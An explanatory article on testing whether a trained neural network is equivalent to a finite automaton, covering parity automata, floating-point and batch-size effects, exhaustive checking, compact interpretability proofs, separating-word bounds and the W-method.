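# Checking whether a learned neural network is equivalent to a finite automaton

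## What does it mean for a neural network to be equivalent to a finite automaton?

A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed, finite number of states that reads a string one symbol at a time and outputs yes or no at the end. A neural network for sequences can do the same job using arrays of numbers instead of a short list of transitions. The two are equivalent if they give the same output on every string, of any length. Researchers who train a network on a simple task sometimes find that it matches a small automaton on every string they try. Whether they can then call the two equivalent depends on what they have checked and on details of the network that are easy to leave out.

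### Languages and the parity automaton

An alphabet, written Σ, is a finite set of symbols, here {0, 1}. A string is a finite sequence of symbols from Σ, including the empty string, which has no symbols. Σ* is the set of all strings. A language is any set of strings, such as the strings with an even number of 1s or the strings that begin with 0.

A deterministic finite automaton (DFA) consists of a finite set of states Q, an alphabet Σ, a transition function δ that gives one next state for each state and symbol, a start state q₀, and a set F of accepting states. It reads a string by starting in q₀ and applying δ once per symbol. We write δ*(q, w) for the state reached from q after reading the string w, so δ*(q, wa) = δ(δ*(q, w), a) for any symbol a. The DFA accepts w if δ*(q₀, w) is in F, and its language is the set of strings it accepts. A language is regular if some DFA accepts it. Many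 languages are not regular. For example, no DFA accepts exactly the strings made of some number of 0s followed by equally many 1s, because finitely many states cannot keep track of an unbounded count. A finite-state transducer is the same kind of machine, but it produces an output at every step instead of accepting or rejecting the whole string.

The parity automaton accepts a string when its number of 1s is even. It needs two states.

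| State | Next state on 0 | Next state on 1 | Verdict if the string ends here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even (start) | Even | Odd | accept |
| Odd | Odd | Even | reject |

On the string 1011 it passes from Even to Odd, stays at Odd, returns to Even and ends at Odd, so it rejects.

The table shows that inserting or deleting 0s never changes the verdict, and neither does reordering the symbols. Nobody can learn this by looking at a matrix of trained weights, which is why people who study the insides of networks want automata. According to a Technion page on extracting automata from recurrent networks, which uses this same parity language as its demonstration, a perfect test score doesn't establish whether a network learned the target language, a larger one, or something that merely coincides with it on the training distribution. In some of the cases described there, the extracted automaton showed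 that the network had learned a subtly wrong language. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) argues more generally that without a formal framework, nobody can objectively verify or compare explanations of how a network works. Saying that a network is equivalent to a particular automaton at least gives an explanation that could turn out to be false.

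### A recurrent network as a state machine

A recurrent neural network carries a hidden state, a vector of numbers, from one symbol to the next. Two functions define it:

hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, xₜ)  and  yₜ = g(hₜ).

Here xₜ is the vector encoding the symbol at step t, hₜ is the hidden state after that symbol, and yₜ is the output score or scores. Training sets the parameters of f and g, and usually the starting vector h₀.

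Michalenko, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *Representing Formal Languages*, write a recurrent network as a tuple with the same five parts as a DFA. The states are the possible hidden vectors, the update function f is the transition function, and the initial hidden vector h₀ is the start state. They note that the network's state space is continuous, so two states can be near each other, whereas distance between states has no meaning in a DFA. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, describes a recurrent network as an infinite automaton.

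One example is a network whose hidden state is a single number that starts at 1. Reading a 0 leaves the number unchanged, reading a 1 multiplies it by −1/2, and the network accepts if the final number is greater than 0. After the network reads k ones, its hidden state is (−1/2)ᵏ, which is positive when k is even and negative when k is odd. In exact arithmetic, this halving network is therefore equivalent to the two-state parity automaton, even though its hidden state can take infinitely many values (1, −1/2, 1/4, −1/8 and so on).

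Real computers store each number in a fixed number of bits, so a recurrent network running on one has finitely many states. Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025) note in *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* that a network with D numbers in its hidden state and k bits for each is a finite automaton with 2ᵏᴰ states. With 100 numbers of 32 bits each, the bound is 2³²⁰⁰ states, a 964-digit number. Every recurrent network run at fixed precision is therefore equivalent to *some* finite automaton, so saying this about a network tells us almost nothing. The claim worth checking is that the network is equivalent to a particular automaton, small enough to read. Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026), in *Differentiable Exact Learning*, call the machines given by fixed precision prohibitively large, and extract a smaller one from the trained network before they prove anything.

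Transformers, the architecture behind most large language models, fit this description less well because they have no hidden state of fixed size. At each position, a transformer's attention layers compute from the whole prefix, the part of the string up to that point. *Transformers are Multi-State RNNs* (Oren, Hassid and colleagues, 2024) shows that a transformer that generates text can still be described as a recurrent network, but its state is a matrix that gains a row with every token (a unit of input, such as a word or part of one). The count of 2ᵏᴰ states does not carry over, because D now grows with the input. The definition of equivalence still applies, since it involves only strings and outputs, but the checker no longer has a ready-made, fixed-size state to compare with the automaton's.

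### The decision rule and the arithmetic

An automaton accepts or rejects a string, while a network produces scores, so comparing them requires a rule for converting scores into decisions. With a single score, the usual rule is to accept when the score exceeds a threshold θ. With one score per possible output, the usual rule is argmax, which picks the output with the highest score. Both rules need a convention for ties. Bollig defines the language of a network separately for "at least θ", "greater than θ" and "equal to θ", which in general give three different languages for the same weights, and breaks argmax ties in favour of the lowest-numbered output. Bollig's definition also excludes the empty string, which the parity automaton accepts, so a careful claim of equivalence should include this exclusion.

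To compare a language model with a finite automaton, the checker has to choose a probability cut-off for counting a sequence as accepted, and the model's language depends on that choice. A cut-off of zero would make the model accept every sequence because, as *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024) points out, practical sequence models give every sequence some positive probability.

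Whether a network is equivalent to an automaton depends just as much on the arithmetic. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) distinguishes the theoretical network, a function on real numbers, from the deployed one, which rounds at every step. In its smallest example, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ equals 0 in single precision (32 bits) and 1 in double precision (64 bits). The order of operations can also change a result, and parallel hardware does not always use the same order. A proof about the theoretical network therefore may not hold for the deployed one. The fixed-precision versions of the theorems by Bergsträßer and colleagues likewise assume a fixed, deterministic order of evaluation.

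The halving network shows how much the choice of arithmetic can matter. The smallest positive number in single precision is 2⁻¹⁴⁹. After 150 1s the hidden state should be 2⁻¹⁵⁰, which standard rounding turns into 0. Since 150 is even, the network should accept, but it rejects because 0 is not greater than 0. It then rejects every longer string that starts the same way. If the acceptance rule is "at least 0" instead, the network correctly accepts 150 1s but wrongly accepts 151. In double precision, with the original rule, the first error comes at 1,076 1s. In single precision on hardware that replaces the very smallest numbers with 0 to save time, it comes at 128. One set of weights, provably equivalent to the parity automaton in exact arithmetic, gives at least four different languages in practice.

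Large models show the same sensitivity, though nobody designed it in. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran four language models under argmax in twelve set-ups that differed only in the type of GPU, the number of GPUs and the batch size (how many inputs the machine processes together). In a 16-bit format, one reasoning model's accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the set-ups. In 32-bit arithmetic, its accuracy did not vary. Runs start to diverge where the margin, the gap between the scores of the chosen output and its nearest rival, is small. At one point where two runs diverged, "know" led "have" by 49.75% to 43.91% in one run, while "have" led "know" by 46.65% to 46.64% in the other. Anyone claiming that such a model is equivalent to a finite automaton would therefore have to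 specify the set-up.

### Four claims of rising strength

For a given target automaton and a network with a fixed decision rule and arithmetic, let D be the set of strings on which the two give different outputs. These strings are called distinguishing strings. People who report that a network "matches" an automaton may mean any of four things about D.

| Claim | What it states about D |
|---|---|
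| Audit agreement | D contains no string from the audit set, a finite set of test inputs |
| Bounded agreement | D contains no string of length L or less |
| Probable agreement | A string drawn from a named distribution avoids D with probability at least 1 − ε |
| Equivalence | D is empty |

Which of the two middle claims is stronger depends on the distribution. If the distribution never produces a string longer than L, bounded agreement implies probable agreement with ε = 0. Probable agreement is then the weaker claim, since it can tolerate a few wrong short strings. It requires more when the distribution includes strings longer than L, as the inputs of a network in use often do, because it also covers those strings.

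Audit agreement does not imply bounded agreement. For example, a network that accepts strings of even length agrees with the parity automaton on the audit set 1, 11, 111, 1111, because the length of each of these strings equals its number of 1s. But the network rejects the string 0, which the parity automaton accepts.

Bounded agreement does not imply probable agreement. The halving network in single precision, with its "greater than 0" rule, correctly classifies every string of length up to 149, which is more strings than anyone could ever test. But strings of length 1,000 drawn uniformly at random contain about 500 1s and practically never fewer than 150, so the network rejects essentially all of them. The parity automaton accepts half of them, so the two disagree about half the time.

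Papazov and colleagues built a less artificial case. They trained small networks to carry out binary addition and multiplication step by step, using records of a correct algorithm running on short numbers. They also constructed spurious controllers by hand. These are finite-state machines that match every step of the correct algorithm up to the training length (3 digits for addition, 5 for multiplication) but stop too early on longer numbers. They need only 14 states for addition and 38 for multiplication, compared with 11 and 32 for the correct algorithms. So a machine with only a few more states than the correct one can pass an exhaustive check of the training range and still be wrong beyond it. The trained networks mostly avoided such rules, although the training data did not rule them out.

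A network can also agree with an automaton on a random string with high probability and still not be equivalent to it. Suppose a network accepts exactly the strings with an even number of 1s, except that it rejects the string of one hundred 1s. A uniformly random string of length 100 is that string with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or less than 10⁻³⁰, so random testing will almost certainly miss it. Trained networks can have more common exceptions that random tests still miss. In one set of nine binary-addition runs by Papazov and colleagues, all nine networks reproduced every step on ten random pairs of 5,000-digit numbers, but only five still passed when the test included numbers that repeat a single digit.

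Equivalence covers infinitely many strings, so testing a finite number of them cannot prove it without a further argument. One such argument is a bisimulation, which pairs the states of two machines so that reading the same symbol from paired states always leads to paired states. Bollig shows that no algorithm can decide in general even whether a recurrent network with exact arithmetic accepts at least one string.

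### When two prefixes share a state

An automaton's state keeps only some of the information in the string read so far. After reading 1011, the parity automaton retains only that the number of 1s is odd. This is enough because, if the same string is appended to 1011 and to 1, the automaton either accepts both results or rejects both. The Myhill–Nerode theorem, which John Myhill and Anil Nerode proved in 1957, uses this property to define a state.

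Two prefixes u and v are inseparable with respect to a language if, for every continuation z, the strings uz and vz are both in the language or both outside it. Inseparability sorts all strings into classes. By the Myhill–Nerode theorem, the language is regular if and only if the number of classes is finite. That number is then the number of states in the smallest DFA that accepts the language. This DFA is unique up to the names of its states and is called the minimal automaton.

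In any DFA for the language, two prefixes that lead to the same state must be inseparable, because any continuation then takes both to the same state. So a DFA needs at least as many states as there are classes. Conversely, the classes can themselves serve as states. The start state is the class of the empty string, the symbol a leads from the class of u to the class of ua, and the accepting states are the classes whose members are in the language. These transitions are well defined because inseparable prefixes remain inseparable after one more symbol. If a continuation z separated ua from va, then az would separate u from v.

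Parity has two classes. The empty continuation separates the empty string from 1, since only the empty string is in the language, and no continuation separates two strings whose counts of 1s are both even or both odd. A DFA that counts 1s modulo 4 and accepts at 0 and 2 recognizes the same language with four states instead of two. Every regular language has infinitely many DFAs with redundant states like this, so Michalenko and colleagues, who trained networks on about 500 regular languages, compared each network with the minimal automaton for its language.

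The definition depends only on strings and whether they are accepted, so it applies to a network as well as to a DFA. In exact arithmetic, the halving network has infinitely many reachable hidden states but only two classes. In single precision, with "greater than 0" as its rule, it accepts the strings whose number of 1s is even and below 150. It then has 150 classes, one for each count from 0 to 148 and one for all strings with at least 149 1s, which no continuation can turn into an accepted string. The minimal automaton of the single-precision network therefore has 150 states, although its behaviour on short strings might suggest an automaton with two.

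*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* turns the theorem into a test for generative models, whose own states may be hard to find. It samples pairs of prefixes that lead to the same state of the true automaton and checks that the model does not separate them. It also samples pairs that lead to different states and measures how many of the continuations that should separate them do so in the model.

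## What does running every input in a finite set prove, and what does it cost?

The simplest way to establish bounded agreement is to run the network and the automaton on every string up to some length L and compare their outputs. This exhaustive check requires no understanding of the network, but it takes a lot of computation because the number of strings grows exponentially with L.

### Walking the tree of strings

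The strings over Σ form a tree whose root is the empty string. Each string w has one child, wa, for each symbol a in Σ. For a recurrent network, the check traverses this tree as follows.

1. Start at the empty string, with the network's initial hidden state h₀ and the automaton's start state q₀.
2. Apply the decision rule to the network's scores and compare the result with the automaton's output. If they differ, stop and report the string. (Skip the comparison at the root if the network has no output on the empty string.)
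3. If the string has fewer than L symbols, compute the next hidden state f(h, a) and the next automaton state δ(q, a) for each symbol a, and go to step 2 with each longer string.

Because the checker keeps the hidden state of each prefix, every string takes one network step, however long it is. Checking all binary strings up to length 20 therefore takes 2,097,150 steps, compared with 39,845,890 if each string were run from its first symbol. A transformer that reads from left to right can save work similarly by storing its intermediate results for the prefix, though these use more memory as the prefix grows.

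The checker can follow one branch to the bottom before starting the next, storing only L + 1 hidden states at a time. Going level by level takes far more memory (about a million hidden states at depth 20 for binary strings), but a GPU can process each level in large batches. This order also guarantees that the first mismatch found is a shortest distinguishing string.

Some subtrees may repeat earlier ones. *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* (2025), a study of recurrent networks trained on parity, uses the same tree to extract an automaton, treating prefixes as one state when their hidden vectors overlap. An exhaustive checker has to be stricter, skipping a subtree only if the hidden vector matches an earlier one bit for bit, the automaton's states match, and the earlier subtree was at least as deep. The halving network reaches only 21 different hidden vectors on the two million binary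 strings up to length 20, so skipping repeats removes nearly all the work. On a trained network it may save nothing, because the hidden vectors may never repeat exactly.

If the walk finishes without a mismatch, it proves that the network and the automaton give the same output on every string of length L or less, for these weights, this decision rule (including its convention for ties) and this arithmetic. The proof accounts for rounding because the walk runs the actual program. It does not cover longer strings unless the checker also has a bound on the number of states. A single mismatch proves that the network and the automaton are not equivalent, without checking longer strings.

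### How the number of strings grows

With k symbols there are kⁿ strings of length n. For k at least 2, the number of strings up to length L is

1 + k + k² + … + kᴸ = (kᴸ⁺¹ − 1)/(k − 1).

The table gives some examples, with times that assume a speed of one million strings per second.

| Symbols | Lengths | Strings | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | up to 20 | 2,097,151 | 2 seconds |
| 2 | up to 40 | 2.2 trillion | 25 days |
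| 50 | exactly 6 | 15.6 billion | 4.3 hours |
| 50 | exactly 8 | 39 trillion | 1.2 years |

A faster machine doesn't help much. With an alphabet of 50 symbols, a machine 50 times as fast can check strings only one symbol longer in the same time. The halving network makes its first single-precision error at 150 1s, and an exhaustive check would have to cover about 3 × 10⁴⁵ strings to reach it.

For small alphabets and short strings, though, enumeration can beat more sophisticated methods. *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs* (2026) studies transformers trained so that they can be converted into readable programs. Its exhaustive checks covered all 335,922 strings of one to seven symbols over a six-symbol alphabet for one task, and 19,530 strings over five symbols for another. For a third program, the researchers used an automated solver, which searches for a counterexample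 by logical reasoning instead of running each input. The solver took about 100 minutes for inputs of total length seven and had not finished after eight hours at length eight. Plain enumeration in Python then checked all 279,936 inputs of length eight and found no counterexample. The check stopped at seven ordinary symbols, but the training data included inputs with eight.

### Tasks with finitely many inputs

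For parity, the checker chooses the cut-off L, and infinitely many strings are longer than L. Other tasks have a finite domain. Addition modulo 113 has 12,769 pairs of inputs, and a network that takes exactly four integers from 0 to 63 has 64⁴, or 16,777,216, possible inputs. Checking every input in such a domain is a complete proof, because no inputs are left untested.

*Small Enough to Know Everything* (2026) proposes studying transformers in this setting. Its tasks are tables of about 100 inputs and its models have around 10,000 parameters, so researchers can inspect every neuron on every input. They can also list every rule in a chosen class that fits the training data, then compute the best accuracy that any predictor could expect on the remaining inputs. The accuracy of trained models closely followed this ceiling (a correlation of 0.95) and never exceeded it in 36 runs with models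 of different sizes. Testing only a sample of the inputs would give estimates instead of these exact results.

Any network with a maximum input length has a finite domain, but the domain can be too large to run in practice. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a maximum input length of 1,000 tokens has about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ inputs of full length.

### Rounding, batch size and the smallest margin

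A checker usually runs many strings at once on a GPU, while the same network may later process one input at a time on other hardware. Even with the same weights and number format, the two runs can give different outputs when the network's scores are nearly tied, because the order of additions in GPU software depends on the batch size and the type of GPU.

Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, measured the effect on a language model with half a billion parameters. They ran 32,640 prediction steps in a 16-bit format, first with one sequence at a time and then with 32. The chosen token changed at 62 steps, all with a margin below 0.05. Repeating the one-at-a-time run changed nothing, so batch size, not randomness, caused the changes. In a separate comparison of number formats, 320 tokens changed in bfloat16 (a 16-bit format that keeps fewer significant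 digits), 45 in the standard 16-bit format and none in 32-bit. Chu, Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *MarginGate*, found changes at 0.3% to 1.3% of steps across five models of similar or larger size in bfloat16.

Rerunning the check with another batch size may not reveal that batch size can affect the results. In one of Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty's tests, sequences of length 512 gave identical margins at every batch size they tried. At length 384, more than half the margins changed with batches of 8 or 16, but none did with batches of 32.

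Recording the smallest margin in the tree, m, is a better safeguard. If a different set-up changes each score by at most ε, the winning score can fall by ε while the next-highest rises by ε, so the margin between them shrinks by at most 2ε. The output therefore stays the same if the margin is greater than 2ε. (With a single score and a threshold, the score only has to be more than ε away from the threshold.) So the pass also holds for every set-up that changes each score by less than m/2 on every string in the tree. Recording m takes almost no extra computation, since the checker computes the scores anyway.

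ε is hard to find because some changes may be larger than any observed, and neither recent study has a proven bound. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty trained models towards a margin of twice the 99.9th percentile of the measured changes, a percentile that some changes exceed by definition. This reduced the number of changed tokens by 35% on a set of mathematics problems. Chu and colleagues start with a threshold of 2ε and then tune it by experiment. In one of their models, when the batch size changed the output, the token chosen in the reference run ranked below fiftieth in the batched run about 10% of the time, which a near-tie between two tokens doesn't explain.

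A malicious designer could make ε large. Szász and colleagues built networks that detect the order or precision of the arithmetic and behave differently in a chosen environment. Such a network amplifies a difference in the last bit into a large change in its scores, so it could pass an exhaustive check with a wide margin on one machine and fail on another.

In a recurrent network, rounding also affects the hidden state, which carries the error forward. For one family of their networks, Papazov and colleagues require the margin to exceed ε + 2ρ, where ε here bounds the hidden state's deviation from its ideal value and ρ bounds the rounding error in each score. They assume the bound ε holds for inputs of every length and support this assumption with experiments. In a finite tree, the checker can instead measure the deviation at every node.

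The other option is to remove the differences at their source. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, compared seven matrix multiplications on three types of GPU. With standard 32-bit routines, none of the seven gave identical bits on all three, although the differences were at most a few millionths of the size of the output. When they fixed the order of the additions and avoided hardware units with undocumented rounding, all seven matched bit for bit. This covers the network's linear layers, but attention and normalization still use ordinary code. They also found that one model's prompt template inserted the current date, so runs on different days received different inputs, which looked like a hardware effect.

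The smallest margin at each depth can also be an early sign of errors on longer strings. For the halving network, the closest that any string of length n comes to the threshold is 2⁻ⁿ, so the smallest margin halves with every extra symbol. The network still passes at depth 20, but the trend suggests that rounding will eventually cause an error, as it does at depth 150.

### Shorter proofs from knowledge of the mechanism

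If running every input takes too much compute, knowing how the network works can allow one calculation to cover many inputs. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) tests this idea on 151 small transformers with a single attention layer, each trained to output the largest of four integers from 0 to 63. A finite automaton with 64 states can do this by storing the largest integer so far.

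The baseline was a brute-force proof, which runs a model on all 16,777,216 sequences of length four. The models were right on 99.92% of them on average, which leaves about 13,000 wrong answers per model. A model with this accuracy is therefore not equivalent to the automaton even on sequences of this length.

Gross and colleagues then worked out the mechanism. The models attend more to larger numbers (about 3.4 times as much for each increase of 1) and copy the number they attend to. The attention layer takes a weighted average over the sequence, so, roughly, a mixture of different smaller numbers can't distort the output more than the worst of them repeated. It is therefore enough to check sequences with at most three distinct numbers: the maximum, the last number and one other. If a model is right on all the relevant sequences of this kind, it is right on the original sequence too. They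 call this a cubic proof because the computation it requires grows with the cube of the vocabulary size. Even shorter proofs replace parts of the model with simpler approximations and use worst-case bounds for the rest.

The table shows averages over the 151 models, where v is the vocabulary size (64), k the sequence length (4) and d the model width (32).

| Proof | Growth in cost | Operations | Accuracy proved |
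|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | vᵏ⁺¹kd | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Cubic | v³k² | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | v²k² + v²d | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, without the averaging step | v²k² + v²d | 2²¹ | 34.9% |

The averaging step in the last row shows how a fact about the mechanism can improve a bound with almost no extra computation. Suppose a proof requires the minimum of f(x, y) + g(y, z), but trying all combinations of x, y and z would take too long. Minimizing f and g separately is fast, but the two minima may use different values of y, so their sum can be too low. If g depends much more on y than on z, we can add its average over z to f before minimizing. The second minimum then covers only the small remainder. In these models, this step doubled the guaranteed accuracy.

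The computation saved over brute force increases with the length of the sequence. When the task is to find the largest of 20 numbers, brute force would need about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, while the cubic proof took less than two minutes and guaranteed 88.4% accuracy on average.

But a guarantee of 95.3% is much weaker than equivalence. It allows errors on up to about 790,000 of the 16.8 million sequences, and only a bound above 1 − 1/16,777,216 would rule out every error. The compact proofs also use real-number arithmetic, and Gross and colleagues leave the gap between this and floating-point arithmetic to future work. The main obstacle they identify is that small errors without any known structure add up. When a proof approximates several matrices and must assume that their errors combine in the worst way, the bound can become useless even though the actual error is tiny.

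### Compact proofs after the first experiments

In one case a compact proof did reach 100%. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) studies networks that learn the operation of a finite group, such as addition modulo n. The proof compares the network with an idealized version built from the paper's explanation of how the network works. As in the argument for rounding, an input counts as correct if the idealized network's margin exceeds a bound on the distance between the two networks' scores. Because of symmetry, one run of the idealized network is enough to check it on every input. In the example shown, this explanation gave a bound of 100%, while one from earlier work gave 0%. The method produced useful bounds for most of the trained networks, but not all. For modular addition, *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) bounds the output of a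 network's middle layer on every input, in time proportional to the number of parameters.

Researchers had to write these proofs by hand for each task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines a way to automate them using crosscoders, auxiliary networks trained to describe the activity of many layers with one set of features. At each layer, the proof multiplies the error so far by the largest factor by which the layer can magnify a difference between two inputs, then adds the crosscoder's own error. On a small language model that writes children's stories, the bounds were informative within a single layer but useless for the whole model.

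In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) check whether a simplified stand-in for a layer stays close to the original when words in a sentence are replaced with synonyms. There are too many combinations of synonyms to test each one, so they enclose each word's synonyms in a continuous region and bound the difference over all the regions together. This works for one layer at a time in models such as GPT-2, but the verifiers don't yet scale to a full model. In later layers the differences were so large that Ladner and Althoff doubt whether the stand-ins still allow meaningful interpretation.

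Recurrent networks remain difficult to check even when they are tiny. *AlgZoo*, released by the Alignment Research Center (ARC) in January 2026, is a collection of small trained models that includes recurrent networks for finding the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. The inputs are real numbers, so nobody can list them, but each network divides the input space into regions on which it is linear. For a network with 10 parameters, ARC went through each region and calculated an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, close to the measured rate. The number of regions grows exponentially with the length of the sequence, so ARC could not use this approach for a network with 432 parameters that takes ten numbers as input. ARC had found no other way to derive that network's accuracy from its weights as efficiently as random sampling estimates it.

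## When does agreement on short strings force agreement on all strings?

If two DFAs with m and n states give the same output on every string of length m + n − 2 or less, they give the same output on every string. Bordais and Neider (2025), in *Learning DFAs from Positive Examples Only via Word Counting*, treat this as a folk theorem and prove it with the standard procedure for minimizing automata. An exhaustive check of short strings can therefore establish equivalence on all strings if the checker knows an upper bound on the tested machine's number of states.

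### The refinement argument

The two automata can be treated as one machine with N = m + n states and no transitions between the halves. A string separates two states if it leads from one to an accepting state and from the other to a rejecting state. After round i of the procedure, two states are in the same class exactly when no string of length i or less separates them.

1. Round 0 uses only the empty string, so it gives two classes, the accepting states and the rejecting states. (If all N states accept, or all reject, the automata are equivalent and there is nothing to prove.)
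2. In each later round, two states stay together if they were together before and if, for every symbol a, their next states on a were together too. This works because the string az separates two states exactly when z separates their next states on a.
3. A round can split classes but never merges them, because a string that separates two states still does so in later rounds.
4. If a round splits nothing, the next round applies the same rule to the same classes, so it splits nothing either. The classes are then final.

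The number of classes starts at 2, grows by at least 1 in each round until the splitting stops, and cannot exceed N. The splitting therefore stops after at most N − 2 rounds, and two states still in the same class after round N − 2 are never separated. If the two automata agree on all strings up to length m + n − 2, their start states are in the same class after that round, so the automata agree on all strings.

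For example, a faulty parity machine might have three states, P, Q and R. P is the start state. P and R accept, and Q rejects. P stays at P on 0 and goes to Q on 1. Q stays at Q on 0 and goes to R on 1. R should behave like Even, but it goes to Q on both symbols. This machine and the parity automaton, whose states are Even and Odd, have five states in total.

| Round | Classes | Reason for the split |
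|---|---|---|
| 0 | {Even, P, R}, {Odd, Q} | Even, P and R accept |
| 1 | {Even, P}, {R}, {Odd, Q} | On 0, R goes to a rejecting state |
| 2 | {Even, P}, {R}, {Odd}, {Q} | On 1, Q goes to R but Odd goes to Even |
| 3 | {Even}, {P}, {R}, {Odd}, {Q} | On 1, P goes to Q but Even goes to Odd |

The start states, Even and P, separate only in round 3. Reading the symbols in the last column from the bottom up gives the shortest distinguishing string, 110, which has length 3 + 2 − 2 = 3.

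Bordais and Neider show that the bound is the best possible for every m and n, even when the alphabet has only the symbol a. When 2 ≤ m ≤ n, one automaton accepts only the string of m − 2 a's. The other counts length modulo n and accepts that string and every string longer by a multiple of n. They first differ at length m − 2 + n.

This example also shows that a tester has to visit every state and also find out how each one responds to further input. With m = n = 10, ten steps are enough to visit all the states of either automaton, yet the two agree on every string up to length 17. In an MIT OpenCourseWare lecture on finite-state machines, the lecturer proposes learning the behaviour of a machine with at most K states by trying all input sequences of K steps, since these visit every state. With K = 10, that method wouldn't tell these two automata apart.

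A simpler argument gives a weaker bound for automata with m and n states. When both automata read the same string, they are in some pair of states after each symbol. There are mn possible pairs, and a shortest distinguishing string never visits a pair twice, so its length is at most mn − 1. *Remarks on Separating Words* (Demaine, Eisenstat and colleagues, 2011) points out that minimization improves this to m + n − 2. For two automata with 1,000 states each, the bound falls from 999,999 to 1,998. For nondeterministic automata, which can have several next states for one symbol, the bound is exponential in m and n. For transducers that emit an output on each transition, it is m + n − 1, because the empty string produces no output and cannot separate states.

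A long distinguishing string may be a poor explanation of a simple difference. Martens, in *Minimal DFAs Witnessing Language Inequivalence*, gives two automata, with 8 and 9 states, where the shortest string that only the first accepts has 15 symbols. A two-state automaton that accepts exactly the strings of odd length also shows the difference, because the first automaton accepts all of those strings and the second does not. Martens proposes using such small automata as evidence that two machines differ. However, he proves that finding the smallest one is NP-complete, whereas finding a shortest distinguishing string takes polynomial time.

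### A parity machine with a delayed fault

Without a limit on the number of states, agreement up to any fixed length proves nothing about longer strings. The following machine tracks parity correctly except after a long run of 0s at the start. The states Z₀ to Z₂₀ count those 0s.

| State | Next state on 0 | Next state on 1 | Verdict if the string ends here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z₀ (start) to Z₁₉ | the next Z state | Odd | accept |
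| Z₂₀ | Odd (the fault) | Odd | accept |
| Even | Even | Odd | accept |
| Odd | Odd | Even | reject |

With 21 Z states, Even and Odd, the machine has 23 states. It gives the correct verdict on all 2,097,151 strings up to length 20. If one of these strings contains a 1, the first 1 leads to Odd, and from there the machine works as an ordinary parity automaton. If the string contains only 0s, the machine ends in one of the Z states and accepts. On 21 zeros it ends in Odd and wrongly rejects. Its count is then off by one, so it also gives the wrong verdict on every longer string that starts with 21 zeros.

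The same construction works for any cut-off L and needs L + 3 states, so raising the cut-off only moves the disagreement to longer strings. This example is consistent with the theorem, which guarantees a difference on some string of length at most 23 + 2 − 2 = 23.

A slightly smaller machine can pass the same test. It replaces R in the three-state example with a chain of 19 accepting states that moves forward on each of the first 18 zeros, wrongly goes to Q on the 19th, and goes to Q on any 1. This 21-state machine first errs on two 1s followed by 19 zeros, a string of length 21. No incorrect machine with fewer states could pass, because with parity as the target (n = 2), the bound m + n − 2 equals m. An exhaustive check up to length L therefore proves equivalence to parity for any machine with at most L states, but some machine with L + 1 states can pass it and still be wrong.

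The halving network in single precision also meets the bound exactly, although nobody designed it to. Its minimal automaton has 150 states, and its first error occurs at 150 1s.

Edward Moore's *Gedanken-Experiments on Sequential Machines* (1956) proved that, for any machine and any finite set of experiments on it, there are other machines that would give the same results but that a further experiment could distinguish from the original. As with the delayed fault, such a machine can copy the original's behaviour for as many steps as the longest experiment takes and differ afterwards. Every claim of equivalence from tests alone therefore depends on an assumption about which machines are possible. In conformance testing, which checks implementations against specifications, the fault domain is the set of machines the tester assumes are possible. A test suite is complete for a fault domain if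 every machine in the domain that passes is equivalent to the specification.

### The W-method

If the fault domain consists of all machines with at most m states, running all strings up to length m + n − 2 is complete, but many of these strings test the same thing. M. P. Vasilevskii in 1973 and Tsun Chow in 1978 independently found a much smaller complete suite, now known as the W-method. *Complete Test Suites for Effectful Automata* (Kocsis, Koenders and colleagues, 2026) describes the method as requiring two sets of strings and a number.

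- The state cover C contains the empty string and, for each reachable state of the target automaton, a string that leads there from the start.
- The characterisation set W contains the empty string and enough other strings to separate every pair of inequivalent states.
- The number k is how many more states the tested machine may have than the target.

The suite consists of every string made by joining a string from C, any string of at most k + 1 symbols, and a string from W.

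To see why this is enough, suppose the target is minimal and has n states, and a machine M with at most n + k states passes the suite. The strings in C lead the target to n states that W separates. Since M gives the same outputs, these strings lead M to n different states too. That leaves at most k other states in M. A shortest path from the first n states to any reachable state among the others passes only through those others after its start, without repeating any, so it has at most k symbols. Strings from C followed by at most k symbols therefore reach every reachable state of M.

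We pair each of these states with the target state that the same string reaches. Two strings that lead M to the same state cannot lead the target to different states, because some string in W would then have given different outputs. The suite's one additional symbol extends this check to every transition of M. Paired states therefore have the same output and move to paired states on every symbol. This makes the pairing a bisimulation, so M is equivalent to the target.

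For parity, C = {empty, 1}, because 1 leads to Odd, and W contains only the empty string, because Even accepts and Odd rejects. With one extra state allowed (k = 1), the middle part is any string of at most two symbols. After removing duplicates, the suite has 11 strings:

empty, 0, 1, 00, 01, 10, 11, 100, 101, 110, 111.

Any machine with at most three states that passes these 11 tests is equivalent to the parity automaton. The three-state machine above fails on 110. The general bound requires testing every string up to length 3, which would take 15 tests.

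The saving is larger for bigger automata. Kocsis and colleagues use the example of strings over {a, b} whose second-to-last symbol is a. The minimal automaton has four states, with C = {empty, a, aa, ab} and W = {empty, a}. For machines with no extra states, the suite has 14 strings, while an exhaustive check up to length 6 has 127. For a target with 100 states and one extra state allowed, an exhaustive check over two symbols would need about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰ strings. The W-method needs at most 69,300, because a state cover has at most 100 strings, there are 7 middle parts, and a characterisation set has at most 99 strings.

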